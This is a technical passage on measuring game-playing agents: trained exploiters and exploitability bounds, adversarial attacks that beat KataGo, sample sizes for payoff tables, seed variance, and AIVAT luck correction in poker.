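The published table also gives the wrong aggregate score for one learner. A Q-learning agent that remembers ten rounds has a return of −0.52 and an exploitability of 8.62, so its aggregate score is −9.14 by the definition. The paper prints 8.10 and calls it the best aggregate score among its basic learners. With the correct sign on exploitability, the agent is about as good as random play.

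PopRL trained against the same bots used to evaluate it, so its return has the same weakness as any score against training opponents. Lanctot and colleagues tested whether knowledge of some bots carries over to others. They trained a neural network to predict moves in games among 30 randomly chosen bots. It predicted 69% of moves in those games and 56% in games among the 13 bots it had never seen; guessing would give 33%. They repeated this with ten different splits of the bots. Much of what the network learned therefore applied to new opponents from the same competitions, but a sizeable part did not.

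Changing how often each bot appears in the pool affects the population return but not the within-population exploitability, which is a maximum over the bots. Adding or removing a bot can change both. The maximum also covers only weaknesses that at least one of the 43 bots exploits. On average, a bot lost by 316 rounds per game to its most damaging opponent in the pool, and by 420 to the best of eight learning agents trained specifically against it.

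## Trained exploiters and how far to trust them

Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters against their rock-paper-scissors bots, and the same approach works in games too large to compute an exact best response. Because the opponent is frozen, it can be treated as part of the game's rules, which leaves the exploiter with a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle.

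The exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Let $\pi$ be the frozen policy, $e$ the exploiter, $b$ a best response, and $u(x,\pi)$ the average payoff of $x$ against $\pi$ over both seats. No strategy earns more than a best response, so

$$\hat{E}(\pi) = u(e,\pi) \;\leq\; u(b,\pi) = E(\pi).$$

A weak or badly tuned exploiter therefore makes any policy look robust. It can also reverse a comparison. Write $g(\pi) = E(\pi) - \hat{E}(\pi)$ for the weakness that the exploiter misses. Then for two policies A and B

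$$\hat{E}(A)-\hat{E}(B) = \big[E(A)-E(B)\big] - \big[g(A)-g(B)\big].$$

Suppose policy A's exploitability is 0.5 and policy B's is 0.4. If a trained exploiter finds only 0.2 of A's exploitability and 0.3 of B's, A will appear better even though it is worse.

The gap can be very large when the exploiter trained against a different policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter trained against a policy that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each learns to play paper. It loses every game to a policy that always plays scissors, so that policy looks unexploitable, although an opponent who always plays rock would beat it every time. A researcher who trains an exploiter against a baseline and then reuses it on a new algorithm's policy gives the new algorithm this advantage.

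### Approximate best response, step by step

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, designed an exploiter for almost any two-player zero-sum game. Their method, approximate best response (ABR), combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game. In a card game it works as follows:

1. Freeze the opponent's policy and start the exploiter with an untrained network. For any situation, the network suggests promising moves and predicts the result.
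2. When the exploiter has to move, calculate how likely each possible hidden hand is, given the opponent's moves so far.
3. Draw one hand from those probabilities and simulate play. The opponent's moves come from its frozen policy. The exploiter's moves favour those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network's prediction stands in for the rest of the game.
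4. After a fixed number of simulations (800 in the card and dice games), choose a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
5. Train the network to predict those frequencies and the final result, then play more games.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and its policy raises with every strong hand and one weak hand in five. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The search must not use the opponent's actual hand, because an exploiter that could see it might win more than any legal best response, and the result would no longer be a lower bound.

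At the end, the exploiter plays the frozen policy from both seats. The sum of its two average payoffs is the approximate NashConv.

### What the learned exploiter found and missed

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare ABR with the exact best response. They tested it on a random player and on an agent trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, using a code library's default settings.

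| Game | Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Found by ABR | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

ABR ranked the agents correctly in both games but overestimated the gap between them in Leduc poker. It underestimated the random player's exploitability by 0.67 and the A2C agent's by 0.32, so a true difference of 0.04 appeared as 0.39. With the same errors, ABR would have ranked the random player as less exploitable even if it had been more exploitable by 0.3.

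A match against a strong opponent can also greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, the A2C agent lost 0.72 per game to CFR+, a variant of CFR that had come very close to equilibrium. A best response would have won half of the agent's NashConv, or 2.39 per game, so CFR+ won only 30% of what was available. The agent's NashConv is slightly worse than that of random play, which the loss of 0.72 does not show.

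Timbers and colleagues ran a larger test in two-player Texas hold'em, using three simple policies with known weaknesses. They compared ABR with local best response (LBR), an older method designed for poker. LBR also infers the opponent's likely hands, but it looks only a short way ahead and then estimates the result by assuming the opponent will keep calling. Results are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game, summed over both seats.

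| Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Found by ABR | Found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

LBR does almost perfectly against the player who always calls because its built-in assumption is exactly right for that player. Beating a random player takes planning over several moves, which LBR does not do. A researcher with only one of these tools would badly underestimate the exploitability of one of the policies. Both results are lower bounds, so the researcher can run both tools and keep the larger result, which here is at least 98.9% of the true value in every row.

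The paper calls this game no-limit hold'em in the text and limit hold'em above the results. The numbers fit limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size. In a no-limit game, an opponent could bet a whole stack on every good hand against a player who always calls, and would win far more than 2.33.

Giving an exploiter more options doesn't always help. Timbers and colleagues report that LBR often won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the size of the pot or go all-in, even though the second version could have made all the same choices as the first.

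ABR failed more seriously in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play with tree search, and attacked copies saved at different points in training. ABR learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter, which started from random weights, never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from. Their AlphaZero could beat the free engine Stockfish at level 5 but at no higher level, so Stockfish at a higher level would probably have been a better exploiter than ABR. They had tuned ABR for the smaller games, where the number of simulations mattered a great deal, but found it impractical to tune it for chess and Go.

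The computation required also limits how often researchers can repeat such a measurement. Each chess or Go experiment used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day. In Leduc poker, ABR took 150 seconds, while computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds. Researchers have no reason to train an exploiter where fast exact code exists, as it does for the five games in the 7,000-run comparison.

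### Three benchmarks, three exploiter designs

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter, with separate policies for the left and right sides of the screen. They trained a PPO exploiter against the highest-rated policy from each method until the exploiter stopped improving. They used the same settings for all exploiters and averaged each result over three seeds. They report the exploiter's win rate as "exploitability", so an equilibrium policy would score about 0.5, not 0.

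| Method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale PPO | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PPO trained only against the game's built-in opponent | not rated | 0.99 / 0.99 |

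League training trains a population of agents, some of them only to exploit the others. On the left side, it leads fictitious self-play by about 600 Elo points, so it would be expected to win about 97% of their games, yet exploiters beat both nearly every time. Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as league training and PSRO make policies more robust than the PPO policy in the last row. The evidence for that is mixed. The exploiters' win rate against PSRO is 0.88 on the right, clearly below 0.99, but 0.97 on the left, which is within the noise. Two-timescale PPO, which has the lowest rating in the table, did about as well.

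Using identical exploiters is sensible, but they may still miss more weakness in some policies than in others. The bigger problem is that nearly all the scores are close to the maximum. If Li and colleagues had also recorded how much training each exploiter needed to reach, say, a 75% win rate, the results might have separated the methods. Human players also found the policies easy to exploit, beating them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

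*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found the same ceiling in competitive Pokémon, where each player chooses a team from an enormous number of possibilities. After 3 million training steps, exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents tested. One of those agents had won games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships.

Angliss and colleagues started their exploiters from a network that had learned to imitate human games, because an exploiter that starts from random play may hardly ever win against a strong agent and so have few wins to learn from. Against the top-rated agent trained with a single team, the imitation network won 4 games in 100 and a random player won 1. All four agents under test had started from the same imitation network, so an agent with a different origin might have been harder for these exploiters to beat without being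 any less exploitable. Angliss and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound and advise repeating the training if the exploiter does not reach a 100% win rate.

The most compute-intensive design of the three comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. Their algorithm, SACL, starts many training games from situations the agents have already visited and where they are still learning quickly. To plot exploitability over training, they saved nine checkpoints from each of three runs and trained an exploiter against each checkpoint, which required 27 exploiters for a single curve. In a game where three predators chase one prey, each exploiter trained for 200 million steps, five times as many as the longest-trained policy. The 27 exploiters used 5.4 billion steps, compared with 120 million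 for the three runs they were evaluating.

Chen and colleagues use "exploitability" to mean the sum over both sides, which is NashConv. SACL had the lowest value on each of three small football scenarios. Its lead was large with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper (0.45, against 0.63 for the next best), but uncertain in a simpler passing exercise (0.35 against 0.48) because the 0.48 had a spread of 0.31.

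In one scenario, SACL had the lowest exploitability, but in matches between the trained teams, attackers trained by fictitious self-play and PSRO scored more often than SACL's against two of the other methods' defenders. Chen and colleagues explain that those defenders were poor and that the other attackers happened to have the right counter. This is the pool effect again, and exploitability is the better guide to worst-case play.

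The exploiters in this study may still have missed weaknesses. In a harder version of the chase, where predators and prey start in opposite corners, PSRO struggled to train even a best response to a prey that moved at random. The final exploiters were trained in the same game with a standard algorithm, MAPPO. Their much larger budget probably helped, but if they had similar trouble, every method would look less exploitable than it is, and not necessarily by the same amount. Training the exploiters with SACL's own curriculum would have helped check this. The choice of exploiter also mattered in *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024). When attackers could see only part of the game, an exploiter with separate policies for different numbers of visible opponents did more damage than the standard one.

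### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trains an exploiter on games against a frozen KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The exploiter learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network but not seeing its weights. To avoid the problem that stopped ABR in chess, the exploiter first plays an early, weaker checkpoint of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later checkpoint or to a KataGo that searches more positions per move.

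The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. ABR had found a similar trick against the Go program it was tested on, which would fail against humans because they remove dead stones before counting.

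Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. Those losses did not show that the patch had made KataGo robust, because a new exploiter, trained from scratch for 2,223 GPU-days, found a completely different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict until about one move before the capture. The new exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it far stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program searching 10 million positions per move.

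The exploiter beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A round robin among strong programs would therefore never have revealed this weakness in KataGo.

The same exploiter did poorly against two other superhuman programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs share KataGo's weakness, but the exploiter mostly failed to reach it, so its win rates make them look much more robust than KataGo. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the ring strategy from the exploiter's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. Other people later beat ELF OpenGo the same way.

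### Defences that worked only against old adversaries

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The exploiter then did steadily worse, and it won 0 of 50 games against one network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved versions of KataGo. It then won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network, even though the network was now searching 4,096 positions per move instead of 32.

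In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with each defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table gives selected results. "Search" is the number of positions the defender examined per move, and "cost" is the exploiter's training computation as a share of the defender's, including any earlier model it started from.

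| Defender | Search | Exploiter | Cost | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring attack, retrained | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring attack, retrained | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 42% |
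| After nine rounds | 512 | New adversary | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | Original ring attack | 393% | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring attack, retrained | 467% | 78% |

Every defence held up well against existing adversaries but failed against retrained ones. The vision transformer is the clearest case. The original exploiter won 2.5% of its games against it, and a version retrained against it won 78%, even though the transformer searched 128 times as many positions per move.

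The nine-round experiment also shows that an exploiter that stalls in training can make a defender look more robust than it is. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own defenders, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat every defender in the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those three defenders were no more robust than the others and that their adversaries had stalled. The final defender had also become weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo with equal search.

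An exploiter's starting point mattered in Go as well. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, came from an exploiter that started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. Exploiters that started from a finished ring attack found variations of it. A researcher who always starts from the best known attack may therefore measure only one kind of weakness.

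### One flaw or nothing but flaws

A more basic problem with exploitability in games such as chess and Go is that it can fail to separate strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability. The problem also arises in practice, since KataGo without search lost all 1,048 games in one of the tests above.

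They propose measuring how hard the exploit is to learn. Beating a player who always resigns takes no training, while beating KataGo took a great deal. Their own Go experiments fit this idea, because ABR needed much longer to find a winning strategy when the program it was attacking searched more.

Tseng and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of possible ways to train an adversary, and $C(T)$ the computation that method $T$ uses. The robustness of policy $\pi$ at level $p$ is

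$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \big\{\, C(T) : \text{the adversary from } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of the time} \,\big\},$$

where the adversary may not use more computation per move than $\pi$ does. At $p = 0.5$, this can never exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because $\pi$ wins half its games against its own copy.

Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment only gives an upper bound on $R_p$. As before, the error makes the policy look more robust than it is, because a poor exploiter wins too little and takes too long. Measuring how much training an exploiter needs solves the problem of the player who always resigns, but comparing two strong programs still depends on attacking both equally well.

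The bound also depends on what the exploiter has to achieve. The ring exploiter could beat KataGo playing without search after about 164 GPU-days of training, but its full training, which targeted KataGo with search, took 2,223. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because their estimate of KataGo's training compute was higher.

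The largest ambiguity in measuring an exploiter's training compute is whether to count the model it started from. The exploiter that beat the vision transformer took 2,632 GPU-days in all, nearly five times the transformer's own 563. But 2,223 of those went into the original ring attack, which already existed. Retraining it took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's compute, and this is the relevant figure for an attacker who can download the original exploiter.

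Some methods find weaknesses with less compute than training an exploiter takes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no training and searches for game situations that an agent handles badly. These situations can show developers what to fix, but a bad result in one of them is not a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because an opponent who starts from the normal opening may be unable to reach that situation.

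## How many games a payoff estimate needs

An exploiter's win rate, like every entry in an empirical payoff matrix, is an average over a limited number of games. The resulting sampling error is the easiest error in the comparison to calculate, and researchers can always reduce it by playing more games.

### One cell of the matrix

Suppose policy A plays $n$ independent games against policy B, with no draws, and its true win rate is $p$. The result of each game has variance $p(1-p)$, so the measured win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. Near an even win rate, $p(1-p)$ is about ¼, so

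$$\text{half-width} \approx \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 percentage points after 200 independent games, ±3 after 1,000 and ±0.7 after 20,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many games.

Ding gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points for the 200-rally cells of the badminton matrix, so a measured win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 62%. Averages over many cells are much more precise. A checkpoint that plays 200 rallies against each of 30 opponents plays 6,000 in all, and its average against that pool is accurate to within about 1.3 points. Ding therefore bases conclusions on large, lasting gaps in the pooled ratings and avoids precise claims about neighbouring checkpoints.

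Comparing two agents through a third opponent takes more games than the formula gives, because both win rates contain error. With 200 games each, the half-width of the interval for their difference is 9.8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 games per agent. If the true difference is exactly 2 points, however, that interval will exclude zero only half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about twice as many games.

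The half-width also depends on the payoff scale and the share of draws. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, as in the exploitability tables above, it doubles to $1.96/\sqrt{n}$. If 60% of games are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, it shrinks to about $0.62/\sqrt{n}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The approximation breaks down close to 0% or 100%, and after an unbroken run of wins it gives an interval of zero width. KLENT won all 100 of its games of Go against GnuGo, but an agent with a true win rate of 97% would do the same about one time in twenty.

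The games must also differ from each other. Two deterministic policies in a game without chance events can play only two distinct games, one from each seat. Replaying them 10,000 times shrinks the error bar without adding information. Random opening moves produce more distinct games, but the payoff estimate then describes play from those openings.

### All the cells at once

A tournament among ten policies has 45 pairs. If each pair's payoff estimate gets its own 95% interval, about two of the 45 intervals will miss the true value on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. One bad estimate can change the order in any method that ranks the policies from the whole payoff table.

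Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for the whole table. For payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution, the average of $n$ independent games misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $K$ cells misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this total to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

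$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 45 cells and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 7.5. About 1,500 games per cell are then enough to put all 45 entries within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence, and about 9,400 per cell are enough to put them within 0.02. The whole table needs about 67,500 games for a margin of 0.05 and 422,000 for a margin of 0.02.

A single cell needs 384 games for a half-width of 0.05, about a quarter as many as Hoeffding's bound requires per cell when the estimates must cover 45 cells. Most of the increase comes from covering 45 cells, and the rest comes from the bound being conservative. With the normal approximation and the same correction for 45 cells, about 1,060 games per cell would be enough. The number of games per cell grows only logarithmically with the number of policies $K$, but the number of cells grows quadratically.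 A hundred policies need about 2,440 games per cell for an error of 0.05, or 12 million games over 4,950 pairs.

Published tables are often based on far fewer games. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, applied the inequality to results among versions of the Go program AlphaGo. The three entries in the table for three versions used 63, 65 and 133 games. The inequality gave a probability of at least 0.78 that all three were within 0.15 of their true values. One version won 61% of its 65 games against another, but an ordinary 95% interval for that win rate is 49% to 73%, so 65 games weren't quite enough to establish which was stronger.

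Their second example shows that a wide range of payoffs raises the number of games needed. It uses a table of nine strategy pairs in Leduc poker, generated by PSRO, with 100 games per pair. A player can win or lose up to 13 chips, so payoffs span 26 chips, and the number of games Hoeffding's formula requires grows with the square of that range. For an error of 0.05 chips at 95% confidence, the formula requires 886,000 games per pair. With 100 games, it guarantees a confidence barely above zero.

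That figure is very pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a game in which half the hands win 13 chips and half lose 13. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods that build game tables from simulations, describe a bound based on Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance into account. If $c$ is the range of the payoffs and $v$ the largest variance in any cell, the bound requires

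$$n \geq 2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\varepsilon} + \frac{v}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

In good Leduc play, the result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 3.5 chips. If hands between the PSRO policies had the same standard deviation, the number of games needed would drop from 886,000 to about 67,000. For win rates near 50%, the variance is close to its maximum, so Bennett's bound is slightly worse than Hoeffding's. A researcher who doesn't know the variance can estimate it from the games, and a version of the bound allows for the error in that estimate.

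Even the better bound can be far too cautious. In one auction game in the survey, with 20 simulations per cell, Bennett's inequality bounded the error at about 5.6. An ordinary confidence interval for the single cell with the largest variance, 13.7, has a half-width of about 1.6. I would use these bounds to plan a safe number of games, and intervals from the actual data to describe a finished table.

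Playing the same number of games in every cell also wastes games. Wellman and colleagues describe algorithms that sample in rounds and stop playing a cell once its estimate is accurate enough, or once it almost certainly cannot affect the equilibrium. The second rule saves more games as the target error shrinks, because the point at which a clearly weak strategy can be dropped does not depend on the target. These algorithms divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the rounds, so repeated checks do not push the overall probability above $\delta$. A researcher who instead checks an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, and stops when it excludes an even result, would find a difference between two equally strong policies about 19% of the time.

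### More games or more seeds

So far, the true value in each cell has been the win rate between two particular policies. A claim about learning algorithms must also account for variation between training seeds, which playing more games between the same policies does not reduce.

Suppose an algorithm's policies differ in true win rate against some fixed opponent, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between seeds. A researcher trains $S$ seeds and plays $n$ games with each. The standard error of the overall average is

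$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{S} + \frac{0.25}{S\,n}}.$$

| Seeds | Games per seed | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 0.016 |

One seed with 20,000 games has an error of 0.080, while ten seeds with 200 games each have an error of 0.028 and use a tenth as many games in total. A researcher with one seed might report the half-width of 0.007 calculated from the games alone, although the real uncertainty about the algorithm is more than ten times larger.

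The two sources of error are equal at about 39 games per seed (0.25/0.08²). Beyond that, each additional game reduces the total error by less than the one before. If one training run takes as much compute as $C$ evaluation games, the most efficient number of games per seed is $(0.5/0.08)\sqrt{C}$, which is 625 when $C$ is 10,000.

Researchers don't need to know the 0.08 in advance to report a valid interval. They can compute one average per seed, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide by $\sqrt{S}$ to get the standard error, which already includes the game noise. With few seeds, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the multiplier must be larger than 1.96. It is 2.26 for ten seeds and 4.30 for three. With three seeds in this example, the interval would typically reach about 0.2 to each side, too wide to support most claims.

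Playing ten seeds of algorithm A against ten of algorithm B gives 100 pairings, but their results are not independent, because each policy appears in ten of them. Suppose both algorithms have a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds, the effects of the two policies add, and each pairing plays 20 games. The correct standard error is about 0.037, but treating the pairings as independent gives 0.016, less than half as much. A bootstrap that resamples games or pairings also underestimates the error. It should resample the seeds of each algorithm and then use all the games between the chosen policies.

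Ding's study tested CRA, an addition to the training method that gives separate credit for where a player moves after a shot. After 3.2 million steps, the agent trained with CRA led the one trained without it by about 154 Elo points. Ding bootstrapped their results against six common opponents 1,000 times, and the CRA agent led every time, with an interval of 9 to 25 percentage points for its advantage in win rate. This is convincing evidence that one agent was better than the other, but because each came from a single training run, it is little evidence that CRA would help again with new seeds. Another experiment made agents return to a central position instead of the positions they had learned to return to, which lowered their ratings by about 250 Elo points on average over five seeds. That result is much better evidence about training in general because it covers several seeds.

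### Poker, where a few hands decide the result

A win-or-lose game scored 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Poker payoffs have no such convenient limit, because most hands end with a small pot but in a few a player wins or loses a whole stack.

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with a big blind of 2 chips and stacks of 200, and found a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand. A match would have about the same standard deviation if one hand in 60 won or lost a full stack and all the others broke even. A sample of 60 hands from such a match would have a 36% chance of containing no large pot. That sample would show no variation, so any interval computed from it would be far too narrow.

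The quantity of interest is the plain average payoff. Using a median or an interquartile mean, as Agarwal and colleagues do for Atari scores, would be a mistake because those statistics discard the largest results, and in poker the largest pots often decide who wins money in the long run. The variance therefore has to be reduced in some other way.

Estimating that average to within 0.1 chips takes about 260,000 hands by the normal approximation, or about 30 million by Hoeffding's inequality. Programs can easily play 260,000 hands against each other, but people can't. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of significance. In their simulations, with a standard deviation of 13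 big blinds per hand, the half-width of the confidence interval after 80,000 hands is 9 big blinds per 100, about as large as the loss itself.

The large variance also changes how many games to play per seed. If an algorithm's poker policies differ from seed to seed by 0.05 big blinds per hand, the error from sampling hands equals the error from sampling seeds at about 68,000 hands per seed, compared with 39 games in the win-rate example. With 200 hands per policy, the error from sampling hands would be so much larger than the differences between seeds that the estimates would be almost useless.

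### How AIVAT removes luck

Burch and colleagues' AIVAT method adjusts each result for luck without changing the expected average.

In a simple example game, a player is equally likely to get a good or a bad hand. A good hand gives a payoff of +5 or +1 with equal probability, and a bad hand gives −1 or −5 with equal probability. The average payoff is 0 and the standard deviation is 3.6. Before any games are played, an analyst estimates the value of a good hand as +3 and a bad hand as −3, so the average value before the deal is 0. After each game, the analyst adds the value before the deal to the payoff and subtracts the value of the hand dealt, which changes every result to +2 or −2. The average is still 0, but the standard deviation is now 2, so the same precision takes less than a third as many games.

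Now suppose the analyst had estimated +10 and −2. The average before the deal is then 4, so good hands lose 6 points and bad hands gain 6. The adjusted results are −1, −5, +5 and +1. Their average is still 0, but the standard deviation is back at 3.6. A poor estimate wastes the benefit, and a very poor one increases the variance, but neither shifts the expected result. For any event $a$ with known probabilities $p(a)$ and any value estimate $u(a)$, the correction is

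$$k = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,u(a') - u(a),$$

and its average over the possible events is zero, because the average of $u(a)$ is exactly the sum in front of it.

Earlier methods applied such corrections to the cards. AIVAT mainly adds corrections for a player's own choices. Good poker requires random play, so a player may bluff and run into a strong hand by chance. An evaluator who knows the player's strategy also knows the probability of each move, and can correct for the move in the same way as for a card.

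AIVAT also uses the known strategy to average over the hidden cards the player could have held. In an example from the paper, a player in Leduc poker holds a queen, the opponent holds a king, and the shared card is a jack. The player calls a bet in the second round and loses 5 chips. The opponent never saw the queen, so would have acted the same way whatever the player held. The player could have held either of two queens, a king or a jack. A queen loses 5, the king ties, and the jack makes a pair and wins 5. If the strategy would have bet the same way with each of them, the hand counts as −1.25 chips instead of −5. In general, AIVAT weights each card by how likely the strategy was to play as it did with that card.

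The table gives the standard deviation per hand in two of the paper's experiments, with AIVAT using only one player's strategy. In the Leduc match, a player close to equilibrium faced one that calls or raises at random. In the hold'em match, a weak approximation of an equilibrium played itself. I added the number of hands each method needs as a share of the number needed when simply counting chips.

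| Method | Leduc: deviation | Leduc: hands needed | Hold'em: deviation | Hold'em: hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 5.76 | 100% | 25.96 | 100% |
| Corrections for cards only (MIVAT) | 4.41 | 59% | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT plus averaging over hidden cards | 4.30 | 56% | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 1.44 | 6% | 8.10 | 10% |

In hold'em, AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed tenfold, including when the weak player lost about 0.11 chips per hand to a much stronger one. Establishing a loss of that size takes about 220,000 hands by counting chips and 22,000 with AIVAT. The value estimates came from a heavily simplified version of the game that did not distinguish most card situations, so better estimates should reduce the number of hands further. In Leduc poker, when both players used the equilibrium strategy that had produced the value estimates, the standard deviation fell from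 3.5 chips to 0.006.

Using more information about the players' strategies does not always reduce the deviation. In the Leduc match in the table, using both players' strategies gave a deviation of 1.78, compared with 1.44 using only one player's strategy. The value estimates assumed that both sides played an equilibrium strategy, so they were wrong for a player who acts at random.

The main practical restriction is that AIVAT needs the probability a strategy gives to every move, including with cards it did not hold. Researchers can supply these probabilities for their own networks, but nobody can supply them for a human opponent. AIVAT still works when only one strategy is known. Correcting for luck is also possible outside poker, wherever someone can measure how lucky a simulation was. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain game in which each simulation took seven processor hours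 and customer demand caused much of the noise. Correcting for the level of demand reduced the number of simulations needed by up to half.

AIVAT reduces only the luck within games, so the differences between training seeds remain.

### A value function fitted to the evaluation data

Although any value estimate leaves the average unbiased, choosing the one that works best on the hands being analysed can give badly misleading results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using the public record of 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals at six-player tables in 2019. They could correct only for the luck of the cards, because Pluribus's move probabilities are not public.

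Researchers gave the value function one free number for every situation in the data and adjusted those numbers to make the results vary as little as possible. Measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, all 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000, with standard errors between 25 and 113. Poker players regard a win rate of 100 as immense, and the players cannot all win because one player wins only what others lose.

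Next they adjusted the numbers to push one player's test statistic as high or as low as possible. Ten rounds of adjustment were enough to make any of the 14 players a significant winner or loser on the same hands. The weakest of these results was about 20 standard errors from zero.

This does not contradict the proof that AIVAT is unbiased, because the proof assumes that the value function does not depend on the hands being evaluated. In the game with good and bad hands, suppose a player gets three good hands and one bad one. If $g$ and $b$ are the values given to good and bad hands, the corrections average $(b-g)/4$ over those four games. Over many new games they would average zero. But an analyst who has seen the four hands can set $b$ to 400 and $g$ to 0, which raises the player's estimated payoff by 100 points per game. This is the same mistake as reporting scores on the seeds used for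 tuning, with many more settings to tune.

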